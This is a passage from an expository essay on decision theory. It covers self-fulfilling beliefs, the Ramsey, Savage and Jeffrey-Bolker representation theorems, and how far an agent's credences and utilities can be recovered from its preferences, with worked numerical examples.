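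Reaber defends Velleman, though he calls his arguments inconclusive. He asks what epistemic purpose a ban on self-fulfilling beliefs would serve, since they do well on truth, accuracy, reliability and calibration. He also points out that if an agent's credence isn't a fixed point, she will be irrational unless she moves to one, so rationality should at least permit the move.

His example of the king's adviser makes the ban look worse. The king of Mars holds the adviser captive and sends her the case history of a different prisoner each morning. He then reads her mind and has that prisoner executed with a probability equal to her credence that the prisoner will be executed. She can't wait for evidence before forming a credence. If she is unsure and has credence 1/2, the prisoner has an even chance of dying. No credence has better support than any other, so it is hard to see what she would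 gain epistemically by refusing to believe that the prisoner will live.

This seems a good answer to the charge of wishful thinking if the agent is right about *b*. If she is wrong, FixDT's eligibility rule lets experience correct false hope more easily than false despair. Suppose Bob's *b* wrongly implies that certainty would get him across the chasm. If he acts on it and falls, he has evidence against his *b* (if he survives). Now suppose it wrongly implies that he would fall whatever he believed. If he has any choice about jumping, he will stay on his side and never find out that he was wrong.

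Even with a correct *b*, the rule doesn't make the chosen belief depend on evidence alone. Suppose two advisers read the same case history and know exactly how the king's method works. One wants the prisoner to live and the other wants him to die. FixDT gives the first a credence of 0 in the execution and the second a credence of 1, and each will be right. If the settlement claim were true, two people with the same evidence and the same standard of accuracy could not have reason to differ.

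One could reply that their evidence differs slightly, because each also knows what she wants. The merciful adviser can predict that she will end up certain that the prisoner will live, and this prediction supports her certainty. Reaber thinks that a long record of ending up at a particular fixed point could support expecting to end up there again. But the adviser's knowledge of her mercy is evidence about the prisoner only because her mercy will determine what she believes.

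## Can an agent's probabilities be read off its choices?

The two advisers to the king of Mars had the same evidence but opposite credences, because they wanted different things. Even if a wish can shape a belief in this way, an observer might still be able to tell the two apart, which is what the identification claim requires. An observer who can't see inside an agent's head has to start from what the agent does.

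Ruth's walk to the bridge fitted more than one combination of credence and utility. A change in someone's behaviour can also have more than one explanation, as the forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* illustrates. April and Autumn are billionaires who fund a malaria charity. Both think that research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a 0.001 per cent chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. That is an expected 100,000 lives, fewer than the charity would save with the same money. Then April comes to think that the research has a 10 per cent chance of working. Autumn keeps her estimate but comes to believe, after hearing moral arguments about the distant future, that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now values the research at an expected 1 billion lives,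 so both fund it instead of the charity. Someone who saw only their donations could not tell that April had changed her probability and Autumn her utility.

A further choice might separate them. If someone offered each woman a small bet at 20 to 1 that the research will work, April would accept and Autumn would refuse. Frank Ramsey, and later Leonard Savage, hoped that enough choices of this kind would reveal all of an agent's credences and utilities. On a stronger view, an agent's preferences largely or entirely determine what her credences are. Elliott (2017) calls this preference functionalism in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*. The view is attractive because it explains how a credence can have a numerical value when no such number is written in the agent's head. If Ruth's credence that she will clear the ditch is 0.7, something has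 to make that number the right one, and her dispositions to choose are a good candidate.

### Ramsey's coin

A bet for money measures credence only if we already know how much the agent values the money. Ramsey wanted to measure credence and utility together, from preferences alone. He began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity does not in itself affect how much the agent values anything.

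Suppose Ruth doesn't care how a certain coin lands, and she likes cake more than bread. She is indifferent between two offers. The first gives her cake if the coin lands heads and bread if it lands tails, and the second does the reverse. If *b* is her credence in heads, then

*b* × U(cake) + (1 − *b*) × U(bread) = *b* × U(bread) + (1 − *b*) × U(cake).

This simplifies to (2*b* − 1) × (U(cake) − U(bread)) = 0. Cake and bread have different utilities, so *b* must be 1/2. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows where the argument uses neutrality. Strictly, the first offer gives Ruth either cake and heads or bread and tails. We can drop the heads and tails and write the same U(cake) on both sides only because she doesn't care how the coin lands. If she thought cake tasted better after heads, the equation would contain four different utilities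 and *b* would not have to be 1/2.

The coin can now be used to measure utilities. We can assign cake a utility of 1 and bread a utility of 0. If Ruth values soup exactly as much as a coin toss between cake and bread, soup has a utility of 1/2. If she values cheese exactly as much as a coin toss between soup and cake, cheese has a utility of 3/4. She might then be indifferent between getting cheese for certain and a bet that gives her cake if her train is late and bread if it isn't. In that case, her credence that the train will be late is 3/4.

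This last step assumes that cake is worth as much to her when the train is late as when it is on time. Ramsey didn't need that assumption, because his outcomes were whole courses of the world. He could let the coin decide between a world with a late train and cake and a world with a punctual train and bread, and so measure directly what each combination was worth to her. But a real passenger can choose only her lunch, not whether the train is late, and Ramsey recognised that to make such offers we would need the power of the Almighty and would have to convince the subject that we had it.

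### What Savage proved

*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) to the betting account of probability, due to Ramsey and de Finetti, and to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived utilities from preferences between lotteries with known probabilities. Savage assumed neither known utilities nor known probabilities.

His theory describes a decision by means of states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be that doesn't depend on what the agent chooses, and a consequence is something that might happen to her as a result. For Ruth at the ditch, a simple version is:

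| | Far bank is firm | Far bank is soft |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | dry and early | wet and early |
| Take the bridge | dry and late | dry and late |

For Savage, an act is a row of the table, a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Sets of columns, which he calls events, have probabilities, and the entries have utilities. The agent must have preferences between all possible rows, including ones that no available act would produce, such as a row where the agent is wet if the bank is firm, but dry and early if it is soft.

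Savage's best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences in some of the states, the choice between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. Daniel Ellsberg devised a famous test of it. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
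|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 |

A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D. The second pair differs from the first only in what yellow pays, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Yet many people prefer A to B and D to C. No probabilities fit this pattern, because the first preference requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. *On rereading Savage* presents this case, and a similar one from Maurice Allais, to show what the axioms imply, not to dismiss them. Still, some of the choices real people make don't reveal a probability, which limits any attempt to infer credences from choices.

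If an agent's preferences do satisfy the sure-thing principle and Savage's other axioms, his theorem says that she prefers one act to another exactly when it has a higher expected utility,

EU = Σ P(E) × U(consequence in E),

where the sum is over the events on which the act's consequences differ. Only one probability function makes this true. The utility function is also unique, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, which is as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

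We can infer an agent's probabilities from the bets it prefers. If Ruth would rather win a prize if it rains than if it is sunny, she thinks rain is more probable than sun. This inference depends on the prize being worth the same to her in both kinds of weather.

### The same choices with different probabilities

Say Ruth has a free day and gives rain and sun a credence of 1/2 each. The second and third columns below give the utilities of her options. Now imagine a second Ruth who gives rain a credence of 2/3. When it rains, good things please her and bad things trouble her only half as much.

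| Plan | Utility in sun, both Ruths | Utility in rain, first Ruth | Expected utility, first Ruth | Utility in rain, second Ruth | Expected utility, second Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Picnic | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Cycling | 12 | −4 | 4 | −2 | 2.67 |

The second Ruth's expected utility for any plan is two-thirds of the first's. If a plan is worth *r* in rain and *s* in sun to the first Ruth, the second values it at 2/3 × *r*/2 + 1/3 × *s*, which is 2/3 of the first Ruth's expected utility, (*r*/2 + *s*/2). The two women will therefore make the same choices, including when they bet on the weather. Dividing the rain utilities by a different number would give a third Ruth who also makes these choices, but with a credence in rain of 0.01 or 0.99.

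Savage's theorem gives the credence of 1/2 because it assumes that each consequence has the same utility in every state, and a museum visit is a single consequence. Savage's axioms do not guarantee this assumption, which is called state-independent utility. One axiom requires the agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, but the second Ruth meets that requirement too, because halving utilities leaves their order unchanged. No axiom about preferences could distinguish the two Ruths, since their preferences are the same.

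A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* suggests that learning would expose such an exchange. Suppose someone's startup has a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion, but he prefers to think of it as a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is the same. He then gets evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed as if it will fail. By Bayes' rule, the 10 per cent should rise to about 18 per cent and the 90 per cent to about 95 per cent. The true expected profit is now about $1.64 billion, so the false probability would have to be about 164 per cent to match it.

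The arithmetic is right, but the founder has made only half of the exchange. He also has to change what his alternatives, such as keeping his job, are worth to him if the startup would have succeeded and if it would have failed. The two Ruths have made the whole exchange, so they keep the same preferences when they learn something new. If they see a forecast that is twice as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't, the first Ruth's credence in rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the second's from 2/3 to 4/5. The museum, the picnic and cycling are then worth 6, 3.33 and 1.33 to the first Ruth, and 3.6, 2 and 0.8 to the second. The second Ruth's values are all three-fifths of the first's, so their preferences still match.

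### Dollars, yen and a dangerous operation

Even without an odd quirk like rain dulling everything, the probabilities we infer from an agent's choices can depend on which prize we treat as constant in value. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example about exchange rates. In a version with just two rates, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow. Ruth is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 200. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in each rate is 1/2.

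But she will also be indifferent between winning 100 yen if the rate is 100 and winning 200 yen if it is 200, because each prize is worth one dollar. If the yen has constant value instead, she must think a rate of 100 twice as probable as a rate of 200, so her credence in the lower rate is 2/3. Her bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms whether the prizes are in dollars or yen. To decide which number is her credence, we would have to know what she wants to buy and where.

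*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987) describes a more painful case. A man's life would be much less worth living without his wife, who needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 on her survival or $100 on a fair coin landing heads. He bets on her survival, since the money would mean little to him if she died. By Savage's test, he thinks her survival is more likely than heads, even though he gives each a credence of 1/2.

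Savage answered that a consequence should include everything that matters to the agent, so that it has the same value in every state where it occurs. The husband's prize becomes "$100 and my wife alive and well", not just "$100". The theory also requires this consequence to be possible in the state where the operation fails, and Savage was willing to contemplate that the wife dies, medically speaking, and yet returns to her husband in good health. He regarded his theory as a framework that could fit many decisions, with some departure from common sense.

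That attitude is reasonable for a decision-making tool but less satisfactory for a theory of what someone believes, because it relies on the husband's preferences about a miracle, which he never has the chance to act on. Savage's method is also circular. It was supposed to tell us what the agent cares about, but we have to know which differences between consequences she cares about before we can describe them properly.

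### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

Since the two Ruths make the same choices, we need something else to tell them apart. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, the economists Karni and Schmeidler (1980) derive both probability and utility without restricting how the agent's preferences in one state relate to her preferences in another. They add preferences over hypothetical lotteries that determine both the state and the prize, with stated probabilities. For instance, we could ask Ruth to imagine that a coin toss will give her either a rainy day at the museum or a sunny day on her bicycle. Because we supply the probabilities, her answers depend only on her utilities. The first Ruth would be indifferent between a rainy museum visit and a sunny one, while the second would prefer the sunny one. We can then combine these utilities with her real choices to calculate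 her credence in rain.

This is Ramsey's offer from the Almighty, except that the subject only has to imagine it. The method assumes that her utilities in the imagined lotteries are the ones she acts on in real life, and no real choice about her day out can test this assumption. An economist who trusts only observed behaviour will object, but people ordinarily find out such things by asking, for example, whether a friend would enjoy the museum as much if it were raining.

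Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, let utility depend on the event. They accept that many probability functions then fit the agent's preferences, and they offer a reason from economic theory for selecting one. This may be all an economist needs, but it doesn't identify what the agent believes unless there is some reason to expect her beliefs to match the selected function.

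A more promising source of evidence is the agent's own influence on the world. Jacques Drèze, who published Aumann's letter as an appendix to an essay on this subject, studied people who can affect which state comes about, a situation that economists call moral hazard. Suppose Ruth thinks she would clear the ditch with probability 0.8 after a long run-up and 0.5 after a short one, and that she can choose either run-up while also choosing among bets on the result. To disguise her credences, we would have to multiply her credence in landing by some factor *x* and her credence in falling by some factor *y*, and divide the utilities by the same factors. The new credences have to add up to 1 for both run-ups:

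0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 1 and 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 1.

The only solution is *x* = *y* = 1, so no disguise is possible. Ruth's credence in rain was easy to disguise because she cannot affect the weather.

This result is encouraging for an embedded agent, and slightly ironic, since Savage's own setup excludes states that the agent can influence. It still assumes that her utility from landing doesn't depend on the run-up. If a long run-up made landing less enjoyable, we could use different factors for each run-up, and her choices would again fail to reveal her probabilities.

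### Leaving the agent out

According to a view called subjective naturalism, a model of an agent who is part of nature should meet two requirements. It should include every proposition she can consider, even those about herself (richness), and leave out anything she thinks can't happen (austerity).

Savage's theory fails the first requirement because only the columns of the table have probabilities and Ruth's jump is a row, so she can't have a credence in "I will jump." The theory fails the second because she must rank every assignment of consequences to states. If nuclear war and an alien invasion are among the consequences, she needs a preference about an act that would bring about the war if it rains and the invasion if it doesn't. The husband's miracle is another example. Savage can't drop these fanciful acts, because he compares consequences using acts that have the same consequence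 in every state. If an agent refused to consider them, his uniqueness result would lose part of its support.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped to develop, does better on both counts. It replaces states, consequences and acts with a single collection of propositions. The collection includes "the bank is soft", "I will jump" and "my credence in landing is 0.75", and each can have a probability and a desirability. Ruth can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", but she doesn't have to consider an act that makes war depend on the weather. The theory doesn't fix a decision rule, so causal and evidential decision theorists can both use it.

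Jeffrey's theory can include the sentence C from the earlier paradox, but it doesn't tell an agent how to form an accurate credence in C. Austerity can also prevent an agent from comparing its options. If Ruth is certain that she won't jump, an austere model leaves jumping out, so she can no longer compare it with taking the bridge. The program in the five-and-ten problem failed in a similar way.

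### Does Savage's theorem support coherence?

Philosophers have also used Savage's theorem to argue that a rational agent's credences must be coherent. Elliott sets out the argument in four premises:

1. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with coherent credences, and only one set of such credences will fit.
2. An ideally rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
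3. If we can represent an agent in this way, the representation is accurate.
4. Savage's events are all and only the propositions in which she has credences.

Most critics reject the third premise. The second Ruth is one reason to reject it, because we can represent her as having the first Ruth's credence in rain. Elliott rejects the fourth, which he says most presentations of the argument leave unstated. Ruth may jump or not whether the bank is firm or soft, so no set of states corresponds to the proposition that she jumps. The same is true of "I will end up dry" and any other proposition that depends partly on her choice. Elliott's own example is his high credence that he will eat dinner tomorrow.

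This matters because an agent's credences can be coherent about one subject and incoherent about another. Suppose Ruth has credence 0.6 that the bank is firm and 0.4 that it is soft, but 0.7 that she will jump and 0.7 that she won't. Her preferences between acts could still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. One could extend her credences about the bank coherently to cover her jump, but Elliott points out that incoherent extensions would fit her preferences equally well.

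Letting the states depend on the acts does not help either. The problem arises if even one state is compatible with both her jumping and her not jumping. If there were no such state, each state would already settle whether she jumps, and there would be nothing to compare within it.

Levi and Spohn hold that a deliberating agent has no credences about her present options, so they would say that nothing is missing. Elliott rejects that view as well.

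Elliott doubts even the more cautious claim that the theorem identifies some of Ruth's credences, those about the bank and the weather. If preferences between acts don't fix her credence that she will jump, something else must, perhaps how she responds to evidence. It would be strange if whatever fixes that credence had no bearing on her credence that the bank is firm. So he thinks it unlikely that preferences completely determine any of her credences. This doesn't refute preference functionalism, with which he sympathises, but it suggests that preferences are only part of what determines credences. It also gives the identification claim some support. The second Ruth may have seen a gloomier forecast than the first, and if credences depend partly on responses to evidence, that would be a reason to attribute the higher credence in rain to her.

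Switching to Jeffrey's theory would bring in the missing propositions, but Elliott thinks it would create other difficulties for anyone who wants to define credence by choice. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent has preferences between propositions, including ones she can't make true. Ruth may prefer rain to a hard frost, but she will never choose between them. Her preference is therefore another fact about her mind, which we have to discover by some means other than observing that choice.

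### Small models

Savage discussed two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it." To follow the first to its extreme, Ruth would have to settle her whole life in one decision, with states that describe the entire world. Savage thought this was ridiculous as practical advice. People actually use small models, which he called small worlds, that leave out nearly everything.

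One could defend his theory by saying that a model of a decision needn't include the person making it. To choose between the ditch and the bridge, Ruth needs a credence that the bank is firm, but she doesn't need a credence that she will jump. This is a good defence of the theory as a tool for making decisions, and it applies equally to embedded agents. But it doesn't help someone who wants choices to determine all of an agent's credences, because Ruth has credences that the model omits.

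Even as a tool, the model can mislead if it leaves out something that affects the states. Ruth's chance of clearing the ditch depends on her confidence, which may change while she deliberates, so a model that treats "I would clear it" as a fixed state will go wrong. The man deciding between Damascus and Aleppo faces the same problem, because his deliberation is evidence about where Death is.

Omitting something from the consequences causes a different problem. "A day at the museum" covers many details, and if some of them are worse on wet days, its utility depends on the weather. Savage saw that a small model can satisfy all his axioms and still give a different probability from a fuller one. For example, an observer who studied the second Ruth and listed the museum as one consequence would conclude that her credence in rain was 1/2, when it was 2/3. To correct the mistake, he would have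 to distinguish a museum visit on a dull wet day from one in the sun, but he would already have to know something about her utilities to see that this distinction matters.

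## How far can probability be exchanged for utility in Jeffrey's theory?

An observer could not tell apart the two Ruths who disagreed about rain by their choices between plans. Jeffrey's theory gives the observer more evidence, because agents in it rank propositions, including "I am at the museum and it is raining". Only the first Ruth is indifferent between a museum visit in the rain and one in the sun, so anyone who knew all their preferences in Jeffrey's sense could tell them apart. But Jeffrey's theory also allows a kind of exchange, in which an agent's probabilities and desirabilities both change while all these preferences stay the same.

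### Desirability as an average

Jeffrey set out the theory in his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The agent ranks the theory's single collection of propositions, called an algebra, by how much she would welcome the news that each is true. The desirability of a proposition, V(A), is the expected utility of the world given that A is true. For two incompatible propositions,

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

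*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) uses one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends, to show how an outcome's value depends on the agent's probabilities. If a swim is worth 10 without cramp and −30 with it, and the chance of cramp is 0.05, the swim is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8. But a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown, so the −30 is itself an average. Bolker, who supplied the theory's axioms, assumed that every proposition can be divided further in this way. The theory therefore has no basic outcomes whose value is independent of what the agent believes.

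Jeffrey gave desirability 0 to propositions that are certain to be true, such as "I will jump or I won't", so that good news has positive desirability and bad news negative. At the ditch, Ruth valued landing dry at 10, falling in at −20 and taking the bridge at 2, with credences of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The average weighted by credence is 3, and subtracting it from each value gives 7 for landing dry, −23 for falling in and −1 for the bridge. If she then learns that she has fallen in, this has desirability −23 on the old scale, or 0 on a new scale based on what she now knows. Schwarz argues in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that this is only a choice of scale and that nothing substantive should depend on it.

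### What the axioms require

In this theory, we start from the agent's preferences and ask when some P and V will fit them. Bolker's axioms require the preference ranking to be complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps, and they add two conditions specific to this theory.

The first is averaging. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum post that recommends Jeffrey's theory for embedded agents, gives the example of Ruth, who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. News that she will visit one or the other should be less welcome to her than news that she will visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology, and more welcome than news that she will visit the Getty. Averaging rules out propositions with probability 0, because if Ruth gave no credence to visiting the Getty, news of "one or the other" would be exactly as welcome as news of the Museum of Jurassic Technology.

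The second condition is impartiality. Suppose there is one letter on Ruth's doormat. A letter from her sister would be worth 6 to her, as would one from her brother, and a tax bill would be worth −6. If she gives each a credence of 0.2, then "sister or tax bill" and "brother or tax bill" are both worth 0, so she is indifferent between them. If her credence in a letter from her sister is 0.4 instead, "sister or tax bill" is worth (0.4 × 6 − 0.2 × 6)/0.6 = 2, and she prefers it to "brother or tax bill". Her preferences therefore show whether she thinks the two welcome letters are equally likely. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result with any other third letter that isn't exactly as welcome as the first two.

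Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain the impartiality axiom only by using the theory it is meant to support, though he adds that Savage's corresponding axiom has the same fault. Bolker (1998) calls impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles" in *The Logic of Decision*, a set of notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour.

The test compares only propositions that are equally desirable. It can show that Ruth thinks a letter from her sister is more likely than one from her brother, but not that she thinks her sister's letter is more likely than a tax bill.

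### Deriving the exchange

Let Q(A) be the probability of A multiplied by its desirability. If we multiply both sides of the averaging formula by P(A or B), it becomes

Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B).

So Q adds over incompatible propositions, just as probability does. Any weighted sum of P and Q must then add in the same way. Choose four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and let

P′ = *c*Q + *d*P and Q′ = *a*Q + *b*P.

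Dividing Q′ by P′ gives a new desirability, which is automatically an average weighted by the new probabilities. Since Q is P × V, we can write the result as

P′(A) = P(A) × (*c*V(A) + *d*) and V′(A) = (*a*V(A) + *b*) / (*c*V(A) + *d*).

The four numbers have to meet some conditions. The factor *c*V(A) + *d* must be positive for every proposition, or some probabilities would be zero or negative. It must equal 1 for the certain proposition, so that probabilities still add up to 1. Finally, *ad* − *bc* must be positive, because

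V′(A) − V′(B) = (*ad* − *bc*) × (V(A) − V(B)) / [(*c*V(A) + *d*) × (*c*V(B) + *d*)].

When *ad* − *bc* is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the agent prefers A to B on the new numbers exactly when she did on the old ones.

This shows that every such change, which we can call a Bolker transformation, preserves the agent's preferences. Bolker also proved the converse, that no other change preserves them. Bolker (1967) restates the result for philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*.

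If we keep desirability 0 for the certain proposition, as Broome does, *b* must be 0 and *d* must be 1. The formulas shrink to P′ = P × (1 + *c*V) and V′ = *a*V/(1 + *c*V). The number *a* only changes the unit of desirability, so *c* alone moves the probabilities. Here is Ruth at the ditch, with *a* = 1 and two choices of *c*:

| | Ruth: credence | Desirability | *c* = −0.1: credence | Desirability | *c* = 0.04: credence | Desirability |
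|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump and land | 0.40 | 7 | 0.12 | 23.3 | 0.512 | 5.5 |
| Jump and fall in | 0.10 | −23 | 0.33 | −7.0 | 0.008 | −287.5 |
| Take the bridge | 0.50 | −1 | 0.55 | −0.91 | 0.48 | −1.04 |
| Jump (either result) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

All three women prefer jumping to taking the bridge, and they agree on every other comparison, but they disagree sharply about how likely they are to land if they jump. Ruth's credence is 0.8. The second woman's is 0.12/0.45, or about 0.27, and she jumps because she would love to land and doesn't much mind getting wet. The third woman dreads falling in, but her credence is 0.98.

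If two descriptions of an agent are related by a Bolker transformation, updating both by Bayes' rule on the same evidence E gives two descriptions related by another Bolker transformation, with *c* and *d* divided by *c*V(E) + *d*. The agent's preferences after learning E will therefore fit both updated descriptions.

The exchange between the two Ruths who disagreed about rain was much freer, because their utilities could change by any factor in rain and a different one in sun. In a Bolker transformation, the factor by which a proposition's probability changes depends only on how desirable the proposition is. If Ruth finds two propositions equally desirable, their probabilities change by the same factor, so the transformation preserves which one she considers more likely. The doormat test let an observer make this comparison.

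### Propositions as arrows

Vladimir Nesov noticed in 2009 that one can mix probability and utility in different ways without changing an agent's preferences. Scott Garrabrant then found a way to draw this, which Abram Demski has explained. Each event is an arrow from the origin that extends P to the right and Q upwards (or downwards, if Q is negative). Since both coordinates add, the arrow for "A or B" is the arrow for A followed by the arrow for B. An arrow's slope, Q/P, is the event's desirability, so the agent prefers the event whose arrow has the greater slope.

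Utility can usually be measured with any unit and any zero. Stretching this picture vertically changes the unit, and moving each point up in proportion to its distance to the right changes the zero. Jeffrey's theory also allows each point to move sideways in proportion to its height. Demski combines these changes by rotating the whole picture around the origin. Every arrow turns through the same angle, so the arrows keep their order of steepness unless one passes the vertical.

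In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork in the road could be in either of two equally likely worlds. In the first, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the second, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (+0.5). In either world, the traveller's credence that he will take each path is 1/2, so each of the four combinations of world and path has probability 0.25. The expected utility of the left path is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, and that of the right path is −0.25.

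Now we turn the picture 30 degrees anticlockwise. Each new P is 0.866 times the old P minus 0.5 times the old Q, and each new Q is 0.5 times the old P plus 0.866 times the old Q. For the golden city, the new P is 0.2165 − 0.125 = 0.0915 and the new Q is 0.125 + 0.2165 = 0.3415, so its desirability is 3.73. The four new values of P add up to 0.866, so we divide each by 0.866 to get probabilities.

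| | Old credence | Old desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world, left (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| First world, right (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Second world, left (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Second world, right (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.29 |

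The left path is still better. But the probability of the first world is now 0.106/0.428, or about 0.25, if the traveller goes left, and about 0.69 if he goes right. His choice has become evidence about which world he is in. The new credences have him going left although this suggests that the city isn't there, because the city is now worth so much more. The gap between the paths has grown from 2 to 4 in the first world, and from 1 to 1.45 in the second. (Demski gives 0.9 for the last figure, apparently by mistake.)

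One reader asked how such a correlation could arise and suspected that the picture was a poor guide to decisions. Demski answered that this was counterintuitive but followed from the axioms. Another reader pointed out that the traveller may be sure that his choice is independent of which world he is in, and that the new credences violate that judgement. This is correct, and it shows that the axioms constrain the traveller's preferences but not a judgement of independence that he doesn't express in a preference.

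The guarantee also covers only preferences about what would be good news. A causal decision theorist would assign each world probability 1/2 whichever path is taken. With the new numbers, left then has a value of about 1.90 and right about 0.62, so left still ranks higher, but in other cases a Bolker transformation can reverse the causal ranking. A causal decision theorist could avoid this only by treating the new correlation as an effect of the choice, so that going left makes the city less likely to exist.

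### What limits the exchange

Because 1 + *c*V must be positive for every proposition, *c* must lie between −1 divided by the highest desirability and 1 divided by the absolute value of the lowest. For Ruth at the ditch, *c* lies between −1/7 and 1/23. Her credence that she will jump and land can range from just above 0 to 0.52, and her credence that she will land if she jumps can be anything between 0 and 1. A proposition exactly as desirable as the certain one keeps its probability whatever *c* is. Taking the bridge is nearly that desirable, so her credence that she will take it stays between 0.48 and 0.57.

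Ramsey measured utilities using a coin whose outcome the agent doesn't care about. His method works only if the coin remains fair once prizes are attached, and Ruth's preferences don't establish that it does. Suppose she accepts a bet that is worth 7 if the coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails, so that accepting is worth 3. On the numbers with *c* = −0.1, the probability of heads is still 1/2, but the probability of heads given that she accepts the bet is 0.5 × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.21.

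The size of the exchange depends on how far a proposition is from neutral compared with the best and worst possibilities. A narrow range of desirability keeps the exchange small for a fixed value of *c*, but *c* isn't fixed, and the unit of desirability is arbitrary. Suppose Ruth also gives a minute and equal credence to a paradise worth 10,000 and a catastrophe worth −10,000. Now *c* must lie between −1/10,000 and 1/10,000, which almost eliminates the exchange for much less extreme propositions. For example, her credence that she will land if she jumps can vary only between 0.7995 and 0.8005.

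If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, only *c* = 0 is possible, and the probabilities are unique. Bolker describes this geometrically in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. The weighted sums of P and Q form a plane, and any sum that is positive for every proposition could serve as the probability once scaled. If all such sums lie in one direction, they all scale to the same probability.

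Most other theories don't allow unlimited utilities, because of the St Petersburg paradox. If prizes can be as good as we like, a gamble that tosses a coin until it lands heads and doubles the utility of the prize with each toss has infinite expected utility. Broome explains that Jeffrey's theory avoids this because we can't attach chosen probabilities to prizes. Each prospect keeps the probability the agent gives it, so prospects can get better without limit provided they become unlikely fast enough.

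But it is hard to say what an agent with unbounded desirabilities would be like. Her ranking could have no best or worst proposition, but some bounded rankings have this feature too. Jeffrey gives an exact condition for unboundedness, which Broome finds "intuitively opaque". A scale that is unbounded on only one side is no sign of extreme desires either, because a Bolker transformation can always make it bounded.

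Broome nevertheless needs the assumption to prove a theorem of John Harsanyi's, which says that if society's preferences are coherent and respect unanimous individual preferences, then social utility is a sum of individual utilities. The proof requires people and society to agree about probabilities. In Jeffrey's theory, Broome can guarantee this only by assuming that everyone's desirabilities are unbounded above and below and that people's preferences are sufficiently independent of one another. He calls these assumptions stringent and gives counterexamples showing that the theorem can fail without them.

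### Restoring a unique probability

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists unbounded utility as one of three additions that make the probabilities unique. The others are comparative judgements of probability, which it credits to James Joyce, and judgements of equal confidence, which it credits to Ahmed.

A single judgement of equal confidence can rule out every Bolker transformation that changes the credences, if it concerns two propositions that differ in desirability. Suppose Ruth is equally confident that the letter is from her sister and that it is a tax bill. A Bolker transformation multiplies the first credence by 1 + 6*c* and the second by 1 − 6*c* (taking the certain proposition to be worth 0). These factors are equal only if *c* is 0, in which case her credences don't change. The traveller likewise rules out these transformations if he judges himself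 as likely to find the city as to meet the bandits.

This very small addition has to come from outside the agent's preferences, because the transformed agent has the same preferences and would make a different judgement. So the remedy assumes that how an agent's confidence in one proposition compares with her confidence in another is a fact about her beliefs, regardless of her preferences.

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) builds on this idea, starting with two rankings of propositions, one by confidence and one by preference. If the confidence ranking is rich enough, it fixes numerical credences on its own. Suppose Ruth can divide all the possibilities into 1,000 parts in which she is equally confident. Her credence in each must be 1/1,000. If she is more confident in rain than in any 300 of the parts combined, but less than in any 301, her credence in rain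 is between 0.300 and 0.301. Finer divisions narrow this range.

To connect the two rankings, Joyce needs a further principle, which he calls Coherence. Suppose a parking fine would be as unwelcome to Ruth as a tax bill, and she thinks the two equally likely. Coherence requires her to prefer "sister or tax bill" to "brother or parking fine" exactly when she is more confident in a letter from her sister than in one from her brother. With this principle and the axioms for each ranking, only one probability function fits. The desirability function is also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

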